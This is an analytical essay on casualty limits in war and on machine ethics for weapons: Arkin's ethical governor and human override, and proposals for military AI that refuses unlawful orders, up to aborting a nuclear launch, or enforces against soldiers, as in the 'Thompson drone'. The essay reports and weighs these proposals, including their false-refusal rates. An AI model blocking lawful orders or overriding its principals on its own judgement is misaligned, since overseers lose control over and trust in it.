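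If a planner subtracts 5 points for each future clash, an average incident means a deduction of 30 points, and some air strikes will no longer rank first. Like the deduction for scarce bombs at the apartment building, this one reflects only prudence, and it disappears if the army is due to leave the district next week. Many of the soldiers who held their fire may still have done so for moral reasons.

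### The reported limits in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

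The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its officers assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

Defenders of the Israeli campaign have since accepted part of the reporting. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* agrees that the army let tactical commanders approve attacks with higher expected civilian casualties than before. Its authors had taken part in a fact-finding visit that included Israeli military briefings. The article calls the change a logical response to a much larger war and notes that the army tightened its rules again in November 2023. It is therefore fairly well established that the army loosened its limits, but the exact figures still depend on what sources told journalists.

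When an army limits civilian deaths per target, the total it permits grows with the number of targets. A limit of 15 per target allows up to 1,500 civilian deaths across 100 targets and up to 15,000 across 1,000. Software that finds targets faster can therefore raise the number of deaths an army permits without any change to the limit. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that the speed and scale of AI decision support may lead to more civilian harm, and that these systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation.

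### How much risk soldiers should take

A former commander of US troops in urban combat argues in War on the Rocks that Israeli targeting practices in Gaza shifted risk from soldiers onto civilians. Writers debated whether an army may do that in a well-known 2009 exchange in the New York Review of Books.

The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin, writing on the ethics of fighting terrorism, argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a strong reason to endanger him. They accept protecting the state's own civilians as such a reason, and also protecting foreigners in territory it controls. Outside that territory, they put the soldier's safety before that of foreign civilians.

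The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that a civilian's nationality should make no difference. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had captured an Israeli kibbutz and was hiding among the people there. In one version those people are Israeli citizens, and in another they are villagers brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer thought that Israeli soldiers should accept the same risk in both cases.

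Bohrer and Osiel's law journal article on this debate adds a third position, the philosopher David Luban's view that the lives of soldiers and civilians have equal value. They discuss the trade-off between risk to soldiers and risk to civilians in terms of a "risk-transfer ratio".

The disagreement is easier to see with an exchange rate, r, which is the number of civilian deaths that a planner treats as equal to the death of one soldier. Each plan's score is its expected civilian deaths plus r times its expected soldier deaths, and the lowest score is best. Suppose three plans would each recapture a building at the kibbutz.

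| Plan | Soldier deaths | Civilian deaths | Score if r = 10 | Score if r = 1 | Score if r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the building | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Enter behind heavy fire | 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Enter with rifles only | 3 | 1 | 31 | 4 | 2 |

The plan that ranks first is bombing if r is above 4, entering with rifles if r is below 0.5, and entering behind heavy fire if r is between those values. Luban's position sets r at 1, so entering behind heavy fire ranks first.

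Under Kasher and Yadlin's position, r depends on who is in the building. It might be 1/3 for Israelis and 10 for Lebanese villagers whom Israel does not control. The model then ranks sending in soldiers with rifles first for the Israelis and bombing the building first for the villagers, although the forecasts are identical. If soldiers' safety had strict priority over the villagers' lives, bombing would rank first even with 60 expected civilian deaths, unless the proportionality rule forbade it.

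Margalit and Walzer's position requires only that r stay the same in both versions. If the army would use 1/3 for Israelis, it must use 1/3 for the villagers. This seems the better answer on nationality, because the villagers have done nothing to lose their protection. But it does not settle how large r should be. An army that was careless with its own citizens could set r at 10 for everyone and still satisfy the rule. Kasher and Yadlin's point about conscripts is relevant to the size of r, because a state that forces people to fight has some duty not to risk their lives too readily.

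If every plan has zero expected soldier deaths, r has no effect and all three positions lead to the same choice, the plan that kills the fewest civilians. This would apply to the drone pilots discussed in *Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025), who work thousands of kilometres from the fighting, and to robots, which have no lives to protect. Many Ukrainian drone pilots, however, work close enough to the front to be in constant danger.

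### When a limit becomes an allowance

Critics of numerical limits fear that commanders will treat every strike below the number as approved. Gersten's account of the cut-off value (NCV) supports this concern, because it suggests that the number was partly meant to permit strikes from the beginning. He says its purpose was to let a general say, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

The Cipher Brief article replies that the threshold determines who may approve a strike, and is not a quota. A commander whose strike falls below it must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive and take feasible precautions. A strike can be unlawful below the threshold or lawful above it. The Joint Chiefs' instruction also treats the estimate as one input among many. *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* (Graham, 2018) rejects the claim that using the American value was a war crime, citing the state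 of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires for such a crime.

This reply is correct about the law, but the critics' claim is about behaviour. Suppose an army raises its limit from 5 expected civilian deaths to 15. If commanders still judge each strike, they will approve some of those expected to kill between 6 and 15 civilians and refuse the rest, especially when the target is unimportant. If they treat the limit as an allowance, they will approve nearly all of them. The best evidence would therefore be the number of strikes within the limit that commanders refused. The Cipher Brief fairly complains that the New York Times left out cancelled strikes, but it gives no count of them either.

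Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, says there is strong evidence that civilians fare better when the limit is lower. This doesn't prove the allowance argument, because a higher limit would probably permit more strikes even if every commander judged carefully.

Under time pressure, people are more likely to treat a limit as an allowance. Software can instantly compare estimated civilian deaths with the limit, but deciding whether four deaths are excessive for a particular target takes thought. Rebera and Wood argue that rules in war always need interpretation, and that following them for their own sake can make it harder to see the moral side of an action. An army could counter this by requiring a written reason for every strike expected to kill any civilians, including strikes below the limit.

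Without a stated limit, a commander still has to decide how many expected civilian deaths are too many, and two commanders in the same campaign may decide very differently without anyone noticing. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-off value as a "forcing mechanism" that made officers discuss acceptable harm before a campaign. Woods thought that commanders far from the people they bomb need such a check. A stated limit also helps outsiders investigate changes in policy. Journalists could report that Israel had loosened its rules because they could compare the new limit with an earlier, lower one.

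That advantage depends on records that armies often do not keep. Garlasco says the US military stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015. The Pentagon said it was generally not practical to measure how well one estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were needed because actual harm differed from the predictions. Without these statistics, an army can show that the predicted deaths from each strike were below its limit, but not how many people the strikes killed.

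## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Casualty limits like the American cut-off value depend on officers to apply them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build limits into the weapon. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan completed a prototype they called an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army Research Office funded the work. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's instructions about when to use force.

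The governor checks each attack that other software proposes, and allows, changes or blocks it before the weapons respond. It does not find targets or plan attacks itself. It follows written rules that a person can inspect. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan advised against using the kind of machine learning behind today's neural networks in any of the ethical components, because an operator cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict.

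### From a proposed attack to a decision

The designers tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds a small enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor applies every step of the algorithm to this target.

1. The control software proposes to attack the convoy. The designers had set it to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.
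2. The governor turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, all of which must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack. None applies to the convoy.
4. It checks a list of obligations, at least one of which must come out true. This mission obliges the aircraft to engage enemy convoys, so the attack can go ahead.
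5. It searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, discards every position that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected harm. If that is still too much harm for a target of this importance, it repeats the search with the next most effective weapon.
6. If it finds an acceptable combination, the aircraft attacks. Otherwise the aircraft continues its mission without firing, and the governor reports which constraint blocked the attack, so that the planning software or a commander can try something else.

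Each constraint is a short record. The one that protects cultural landmarks looks like this, with the full description shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | No attacks close to cultural property |
| Full description | Protects buildings used for religion, art, science and similar purposes |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

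The software uses the origin and the two descriptions to explain the decision to an operator, not to make it. Prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay in the governor's memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement change with each mission.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has a duty to make. If an attack is lawful but no obligation requires it, the robot does not fire. Arkin and colleagues wanted this partly because a written obligation helps show who is responsible for the killing.

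### The convoy and the cemetery

The designers rated each target's importance from 1 to 5 and set the collateral damage they would accept at each level: none for a 1, low for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4, and high for a 5. They rated the convoy at 2. The governor chose a bomb and rejected release positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protected it, or the apartment building, because that would be too much damage for a target rated 2. It allowed the attack from a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

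The table lets the limit on harm rise with the importance of the target, unlike a fixed limit on deaths. But whoever filled in the table made the judgement about proportionality, and the governor only looks up the result. For a target rated 5, the table sets no upper limit on harm.

The search also stops at the first weapon that passes. In the designers' invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm them only within 20 feet. The missile would probably have spared the taxi, but the search never reached it because the bomb had already passed. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the convoy is about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might accept that lower chance to protect the people in the taxi,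 but the governor cannot make that trade because it reduces harm only among the ways of using the most effective weapon that passes.

In the other published scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks applies. Arkin and colleagues based this scenario on the US military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006.

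The governor reproduces that choice only because of where the funeral takes place. If the same men buried their dead in an open field inside the kill zone, none of the designers' published prohibitions for these scenarios would apply. Someone who thinks it wrong to bomb mourners would object just as much to an attack there. A programmer could add a rule about funerals if the sensors could recognise them.

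Two scenarios written by the system's builders can show that its logic runs as intended, but not how often it would be right in a war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin later called the work "baby-steps" and did not claim that it was ready for the field. Much of the later work was for civilian use. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argued that robots for eldercare, childcare and entertainment need moral standards too, and Arkin's laboratory worked on an ethical architecture for robots in health care, including the care of people with Parkinson's disease.

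### Robots that need not protect themselves

Arkin claims that a robot could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that it would behave perfectly. The later essay *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends the same standard of doing better than the average soldier.

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons why robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers. The most important here is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the man does have a gun, the army loses only a machine. Robots may also have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no anger or fear. They need not ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect, a failing that Arkin thinks contributed to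 the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might deter some.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

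These answers are disturbing, but most of them measure attitudes, and the survey gives no figure for unlawful killings. There are also no equivalent data for robots, so Arkin compares the recorded failings of real soldiers with the expected virtues of robots that did not exist. Robots could also fail differently from a single angry soldier, because every robot with the same faulty rule would make the same mistake.

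The argument about self-preservation is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how badly soldiers behave. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot can and should put civilian lives above its own existence, and that nobody could excuse a civilian death as the robot's self-defense. The prototype fits this view, since its estimate of harm counts damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, but not harm to the aircraft itself.

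But soldiers are often in danger near the robot. Arkin and colleagues allow a robot to defend troops who are under attack, and a delay can then get those troops killed. An army might also be less willing to lose the robot than Arkin assumes, especially if it is expensive or the only one protecting a unit.

The governor treats the loss of military advantage even more simply. When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor does not calculate what the escaped enemy may do later. In the cemetery, the aircraft would have held its fire whether the mourners were new recruits or the Taliban's entire leadership. Hard constraints are meant to hold regardless of such consequences, which is also why Arkin's design lets people overrule them.

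### The responsibility advisor and the override

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because someone must be held responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for a robot's decision. Arkin responded with the responsibility advisor, a program that requires people to accept responsibility before the robot is sent on a mission.

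The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, then chooses a mission that a superior has approved. The program describes in plain language each obligation to use force, followed by news reports of relevant cases. The operator must accept the obligations one at a time. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

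Arkin and colleagues tested whether the program showed the right obligations and prohibitions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One test used the cemetery. The other used video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then instructed to kill the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the correct rules both times. The researchers left for later experiments the question of whether operators who read such screens obey the law more often. People who click through the same warnings every day may well stop reading them.

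During the mission, people can override the governor to stop an attack or, with more difficulty, to allow one. One operator can stop an attack immediately, for any reason, without explaining it first. Arkin, quoted in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, compared this control to a big red button. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The program lists each rule they are about to break, the operator must acknowledge every one, and a message goes to military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the people controlling it, and they are responsible for what it does.

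The justification for this override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a leader may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues reserve that decision for humans. They generally advise against using the override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out of the design, so that the system can only err by not firing. That seems right for a weapon that thousands of operators might use, since many of them would be tempted to use the override and very few would ever face the kind of catastrophe Walzer had in mind.

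### What the rules need to know

The governor takes statements such as "the target is identified" as input, and the simulation supplied correct ones. In a real war, most of the difficulty would be in getting those statements right.

The design allows for some doubt. The sensing software attaches a degree of certainty to each identification, and the robot may attack only if the certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission. Below the threshold, the robot can move closer or look from another angle. Like the 5 per cent limit in the strike case, the threshold lets mistakes add up over many attacks. It also works only if the stated certainty is accurate. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, the software may assign a high certainty to the wrong identification. It will then produce no statement about a school, and the prohibition that should have protected the children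 will be evaluated as false.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, which makes tanks and hospitals easier to identify. It helps less with people, because whether someone is a fighter often depends on what they are doing and why. The best recognition software now uses neural networks, so a modern version of the governor would apply rules that anyone can read to classifications that are hard to explain.

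Many of the rules use categories that depend on context. The programmer has to choose what distance counts as "near" a cultural landmark, and a fighter who learns it can camp just inside. Hospitals are harder because under the Geneva Conventions they can lose their protection if fighters use them to attack the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. The governor's simpler rule protects civilian hospitals in all circumstances, which errs towards holding fire and may be deliberate. Surrender is harder still. The algorithm has a branch that reclassifies a person who surrenders as a non-combatant and directs friendly forces to take a prisoner, but it is useful only if the sensors can distinguish a man who is giving up from one who has put down his rifle to reload a mortar.

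Arkin concedes most of this. He counts identifying targets and recognising people who are out of the fight among the profound technical challenges, and doesn't expect quick or easy progress. He replies that a robot doesn't need to understand every situation if commanders use it only in narrow ones, an approach he calls bounded morality. He means wars between states rather than counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. He also supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards. These restrictions are reasonable, but they exclude a large share of the cases in which soldiers mistreat civilians, including those in the Iraq war, where his survey data came from.

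### The naked soldier

Even with perfect sensors and clear rules, the law of war can allow a shot that a soldier does not want to take. Walzer collects such cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran past holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man looked to him like a fellow creature and no longer like a Fascist.

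If the governor's aircraft found the bather alone inside the kill zone, no prohibition would apply, so the result would depend on the obligations. In the designers' mission, the authorised targets included groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. If no obligation covered a lone soldier, the aircraft would leave the bather alone, and it would do the same for a soldier cleaning a machine gun by himself. If the mission obliged it to engage every enemy soldier, it would attack both unless the algorithm failed to find a permissible weapon, and that last step can stop an attack only to protect other people or buildings. Once an obligation applies to a lawful target, the algorithm cannot spare him for his own sake.

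A programmer could add a prohibition on attacking anyone who is bathing. That would protect the man Graves saw, but not the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers. It would also make sparing a bather an obligation, whereas Graves's and Orwell's reluctance was merciful partly because they could have fired without breaking any rule.

Arkin's group did try to give a robot something like a moral emotion. Their ethical adaptor, also demonstrated in 2009, uses a model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour after it has done something unethical. The adaptor would not lead the robot to show mercy to the bather, though, because killing him breaks no rule and so would not trigger guilt. Sympathy would come closer to mercy, and in an online survey that Arkin ran for the same project, 59 per cent of respondents thought it would be beneficial in a military robot, compared with 49 per cent for guilt,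 while 75 per cent opposed anger. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the wider public may think differently.

Arkin's main reply is that a robot does not need all of a human's moral faculties. He argues that if robots follow the law better than soldiers do, fewer civilians will die, and that this could even create a moral duty to use them. An army that loses a few acts of mercy towards enemy soldiers but prevents a massacre of villagers has probably done more good overall, especially since a spared soldier may kill someone the next day.

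But nobody knows how many acts of mercy such an army would lose. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that in one group of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his numbers. Arkin presents the numbers as evidence that soldiers lack an "offensive spirit". Some of those men were surely frightened or confused, but others may have been unwilling to kill. Sharkey (2012) writes that weapons used from a distance help fighters overcome two obstacles, the fear of being killed and the resistance to killing. Because a robot has neither, using one protects civilians from soldiers who shoot too early out of fear, but it also takes away the protection that enemy soldiers have had from human reluctance to kill.

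Sparrow later argued in *Robots and Respect* that the case for letting machines choose targets in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but that there is still something ethically wrong with letting them do so.

Arkin's design leaves the most room for mercy in the operator's power to stop an attack. An operator who sees the bather on a screen can call off the attack without giving a reason, which is more freedom than the governor has and perhaps more than a sniper has with an officer beside him. But the operator has to be watching, have time to react, and see a man in a bath rather than a marker labelled as a target. One of Arkin's six reasons for preferring robots is that they can process information and respond faster than any person. The more an army uses that speed, the less often an operator can intervene.

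## Proposals for machines that refuse unlawful orders

Arkin's governor can veto an attack that other software proposes, but people have ordered or carried out many of the worst crimes in war. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight the Viet Cong. They found mostly women, children and old men, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who was scouting for the soldiers, stopped some of the killing.

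### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Thompson's job was to fly ahead of the troops and draw enemy fire. In *Hugh Thompson*, he recalls seeing only one armed man of fighting age all day. Everywhere else he saw the bodies of infants, women and very old men, and as far as he knew the soldiers captured no weapons. He called for help for a wounded woman and marked her position with smoke. A captain walked up, nudged her with his foot and shot her. Thompson then asked a sergeant to help the wounded people in a ditch. The sergeant said he would help them out of their misery, which Thompson took as a joke. As the helicopter left, a crew member saw the sergeant firing into the ditch.

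Later Thompson found about ten civilians sheltering in a bunker, and American soldiers nearby said they would get them out with a hand grenade. He asked the soldiers to wait, told his crew to shoot them if they fired on the civilians, and brought the civilians out himself. One of the gunships escorting him flew the civilians to safety in two trips. His crew also pulled a living child from the ditch. Back at base, he reported what he had seen and threatened to stop flying, and the commander of the operation ordered the ground troops to stop the killing.

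Thompson's order was to scout, which was lawful, so a machine that checked only the orders it received would have had nothing to refuse. To do what he did, it would have had to judge its own side's conduct and have permission to act on that judgement.

Artillery had shelled the village before the troops landed, so the bodies alone did not prove a crime. After rescuing the child, Thompson considered whether shells had killed the people in the ditch, but nearly every house had a bunker where villagers would have sheltered. He also rejected the possibility that a shell had hit them as they fled, and concluded that soldiers had marched them into the ditch and murdered them.

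Image recognition could help a machine with the first step, noticing that the dead were not fighters. The later steps required knowing how Vietnamese villagers protected themselves and what a sergeant might mean by a grim remark, which even Thompson misread at first. By his count, he asked for help three times, and each time soldiers killed the people he wanted them to help. A drone that reported wounded civilians to the nearest friendly unit would have led the killers to the survivors at My Lai, though the same rule would be sensible almost anywhere else.

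### The law on disobedience

Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, lists the power to give orders and the duty to obey them among the rules that make armed forces efficient. But a soldier cannot always excuse a crime by pleading superior orders, the defence that someone above him told him to commit it. The American manual for courts-martial, quoted in War on the Rocks, allows that defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known" that it was.

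Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon at My Lai, said he had followed orders, but a court-martial convicted him. *United States, Appellee v William L. Calley, Jr* (Quinn, 1973), the main opinion on his appeal, upheld his conviction for the premeditated murder of 22 people and an assault on a child of about two with intent to murder. Lawyers call an order to do such things manifestly unlawful, meaning so plainly illegal that a soldier who obeys it cannot use it as a defence.

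The appeal judges in *United States v. Calley* disagreed about whether this test was fair. Darden thought it too strict for combat because it allows severe punishment of soldiers whose training inclines them not to challenge their superiors. The concurring judge defended the test and noted that its drafters knew how badly disobedience harms an army.

Soldiers also take a risk when they refuse orders. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that military law treated a soldier who refused an order as guilty until he proved at his court-martial that the order was illegal, and that this defence rarely succeeded. The ICRC acknowledges in its training material that the duty to refuse is simple to state but much harder to carry out.

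In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the British legal scholars Grimal and Pollard contrasted a narrow American rule on disobedience with a wider German one. American soldiers must disobey unlawful orders, but by law they need only recognise obvious crimes. Under German doctrine, soldiers should not carry out an order that violates human dignity, is of no use to the service, or cannot reasonably be expected of them.

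American and German courts treated two officers who objected to the Iraq war differently. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The American court did not let him argue this in his defence, and he left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major had refused to work on a NATO software project that might support the same war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, citing his freedom of conscience, and he was entitled to a different task. The court said that soldiers owe a "thinking" obedience.

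The contrast is smaller for war crimes. Germany's code of international crimes, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order*, also excuses a soldier who did not realise an order was unlawful, unless it was manifestly unlawful. The two countries therefore apply similar tests to soldiers who obey, and differ more in how they treat soldiers who refuse.

### Grimal and Pollard's chain of tests

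Grimal and Pollard propose a machine that would refuse more orders than the American rule requires but fewer than the German rule might require. It could be a missile, the computer in a fighter jet, an unarmed robot or software at headquarters. In their main version, the machine can block an order to use force but cannot decide on its own to use force. It has separate systems that each test one thing.

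1. The first system checks that the order is authentic.
2. The second runs three checks continuously, for distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.
3. The third compares the order with other treaties, human rights law, military manuals and the rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that the person who gave the order is acting from revenge, fear or self-preservation.
4. If any check fails, the machine refuses. In a passive refusal, it tells the order-giver about the problem and lets them give a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but accepts similar orders later. In a preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders. If every check succeeds, the order goes ahead, and the machine can keep repeating the tests.

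The continuous proportionality check is the most useful part of the proposal because the facts can change after a commander approves a strike. For example, a bus may stop beside the target a minute later. Grimal and Pollard imagine a missile that detects a hospital next to its target and turns away or destroys itself.

The check on motives is much harder to defend. Grimal and Pollard want the machine to reject even a lawful order if it detects a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation. They suggest that an order which is legal but breaks the rules of engagement may reveal revenge, but a check against those rules would catch that order without assessing motives. Suppose two commanders order the same lawful strike, one calm and the other furious because the enemy killed his friend. The same people die in both cases. The second commander's anger is a good reason to recheck his estimates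 of military value and civilian harm, but if they are sound, it is hard to see what refusing would achieve. Refusing an order because it was motivated by self-preservation seems worse, since troops under attack have a legitimate interest in staying alive.

Grimal and Pollard leave human dignity out of the test. They consider it undefined and impossible to quantify, and point out that war itself is undignified. Their machine would therefore probably allow a sniper to shoot Graves's bathing soldier, unless the rules of engagement protected him.

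They also argue that armies will sometimes have a legal duty to use such machines, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. They compare the machine to an anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake by lowering the aircraft's nose. The comparison also shows the danger because, as they acknowledge, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

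### From a landmine to a nuclear launch

Grimal and Pollard apply their tests to four scenarios, only the last of which involves nuclear weapons. The first is an anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone puts enough pressure on it or snags a tripwire. It has no way to refuse, so people must make every moral decision before they lay it.

In the second case, a fighter pilot decides to fire at an enemy aircraft. The pilot's login authenticates the order, and the aircraft's sensors confirm the target. But the computer may have information the pilot lacks, for example that debris would fall on civilians or friendly troops. It should then refuse passively or actively, so that the pilot can still fire later. It might also refuse because the aircraft has entered a no-fly zone. A machine following the American rule would ignore the no-fly zone if the attack was otherwise lawful. Grimal and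 Pollard accept that refusing may slightly increase the danger to the pilot.

In the third scenario, software at headquarters orders a humanoid combat robot to secure a block full of enemy fighters and obtain information about a future attack "by any means necessary". The robot treats these as two orders. It can secure the block if the usual checks succeed, but it should ask what the second order means. If nobody can answer, it should use only lawful means and refuse to torture anyone, even if its government has approved torture. Grimal and Pollard have in mind the administration of George W. Bush, which defined torture narrowly to justify harsh interrogations. They hold that military manuals may add detail to international law but may not weaken it.

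In the last scenario, two nuclear powers are at war, and one country's president orders a nuclear attack. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites before all communications fail. The machine checks that the order is authentic, and refuses it if there is no legitimate military target or the evidence suggests that the target is the civilian population. It has no job or family to fear for when it refuses.

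Proportionality is harder for a machine to check. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the machine might have to count this check as satisfied if strategic command has authorised the launch and the expected civilian deaths. That would leave the most important judgement with the people whose order the machine is supposed to check.

The machine then checks whether another weapon or method would achieve a similar result. If so, it should stop the launch, at least until it gets more information. If the country has already tried everything else, the order passes this check. A machine following the American rule would probably allow the launch in either case, because the International Court of Justice did not rule that every use of nuclear weapons is unlawful. A machine following the German rule would almost always stop it. Grimal and Pollard think this gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns.

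The preferred design in one paper is a passive refusal, in which a submarine commander would receive a warning, likened to a gut feeling, but could still launch. The paper's conclusion, however, says that the machine should abort a nuclear launch if any test raises a red flag. A warning leaves the decision with a person, as it was when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alert false in 1983. If the machine could abort launches itself, a software fault could disable a country's nuclear forces.

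Once an order has gone to several launch sites, one crew may refuse while another fires. Grimal and Pollard therefore think the machine is most useful near the top of the chain of command, perhaps even in the briefcase that accompanies the American president.

### The Thompson drone

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone in Thompson's place above My Lai. They say this "Thompson drone" is not yet possible but is becoming plausible, because infantry units already train with drones and companies advertise software that distinguishes unarmed civilians from combatants.

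Probasco and Jang describe three roles for an AI drone. As a tool, it would do a narrow task, such as sending back video. As a coach, it could tell soldiers that the people below were civilians and recommend that they stop firing, but the soldiers could ignore it. As an enforcer, it would leave them no real choice, for example by threatening to shoot. A drone that reported disobedient soldiers to headquarters would fall between coach and enforcer. Probasco and Jang do not recommend giving AI more authority, and want commanders to think about how each role would affect soldiers' own judgement.

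An AI coach would probably have failed at My Lai. In the account that Probasco and Jang quote, Lieutenant Calley told Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who confronted him, to mind his own business. The soldiers already knew they were killing children, so better information would not have stopped most of them. A coach might help more when troops are frightened or mistaken, for instance when they are about to fire on a house they wrongly believe is occupied by the enemy.

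Reporting to headquarters works only if someone there acts on the report. Headquarters received Thompson's early radio messages, but the massacre stopped only after he angrily reported it in person. Senior officers later helped cover up the killings. Video from a drone would have been harder to deny than a pilot's account, though officers can restrict access to it.

As an enforcer, the drone would come closest to what Thompson did at the bunker, but it would lack some of his influence. He put himself in danger, and soldiers who shot at him would have been shooting at an American. They might destroy a drone with little hesitation. Thompson also suffered for intervening. CBS News reports that the US military treated him as a traitor for years before the Army Aviation Hall of Fame admitted him. A machine can't lose friends or a career, which makes refusal easier but may also make it less persuasive.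 An armed enforcer that misread the scene could also kill its own side's soldiers during a lawful fight.

### How many refusals would be right

Unlawful orders are probably rare in a disciplined army, so even an accurate machine's refusals would be unreliable. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and that the machine refuses 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of lawful orders. It would then refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones.

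Correct refusals: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Wrong refusals: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Share of refusals that are correct: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8 per cent

Suppose a unit receives 10,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and a machine refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. The machine would block about 11 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stopped. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about one lawful order in 1,100. The result also depends on how many of the unit's orders are unlawful. If 100 of the 10,000 were unlawful, about 48 per cent of the same machine's refusals would be correct.

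Grimal and Pollard's chain of tests could lead to more wrongful refusals. It contains at least five checks, and the machine refuses an order that fails any of them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and each of five checks wrongly fails 1 per cent of lawful orders, independently of the others. The chain then refuses about 4.9 per cent of the lawful orders, or 490. Even if it catches 9 of the 10 unlawful orders, fewer than 2 per cent of its refusals are correct. Repeating the checks continuously gives each lawful order more chances to fail. Extra checks make the machine safer only by letting fewer unlawful orders through.

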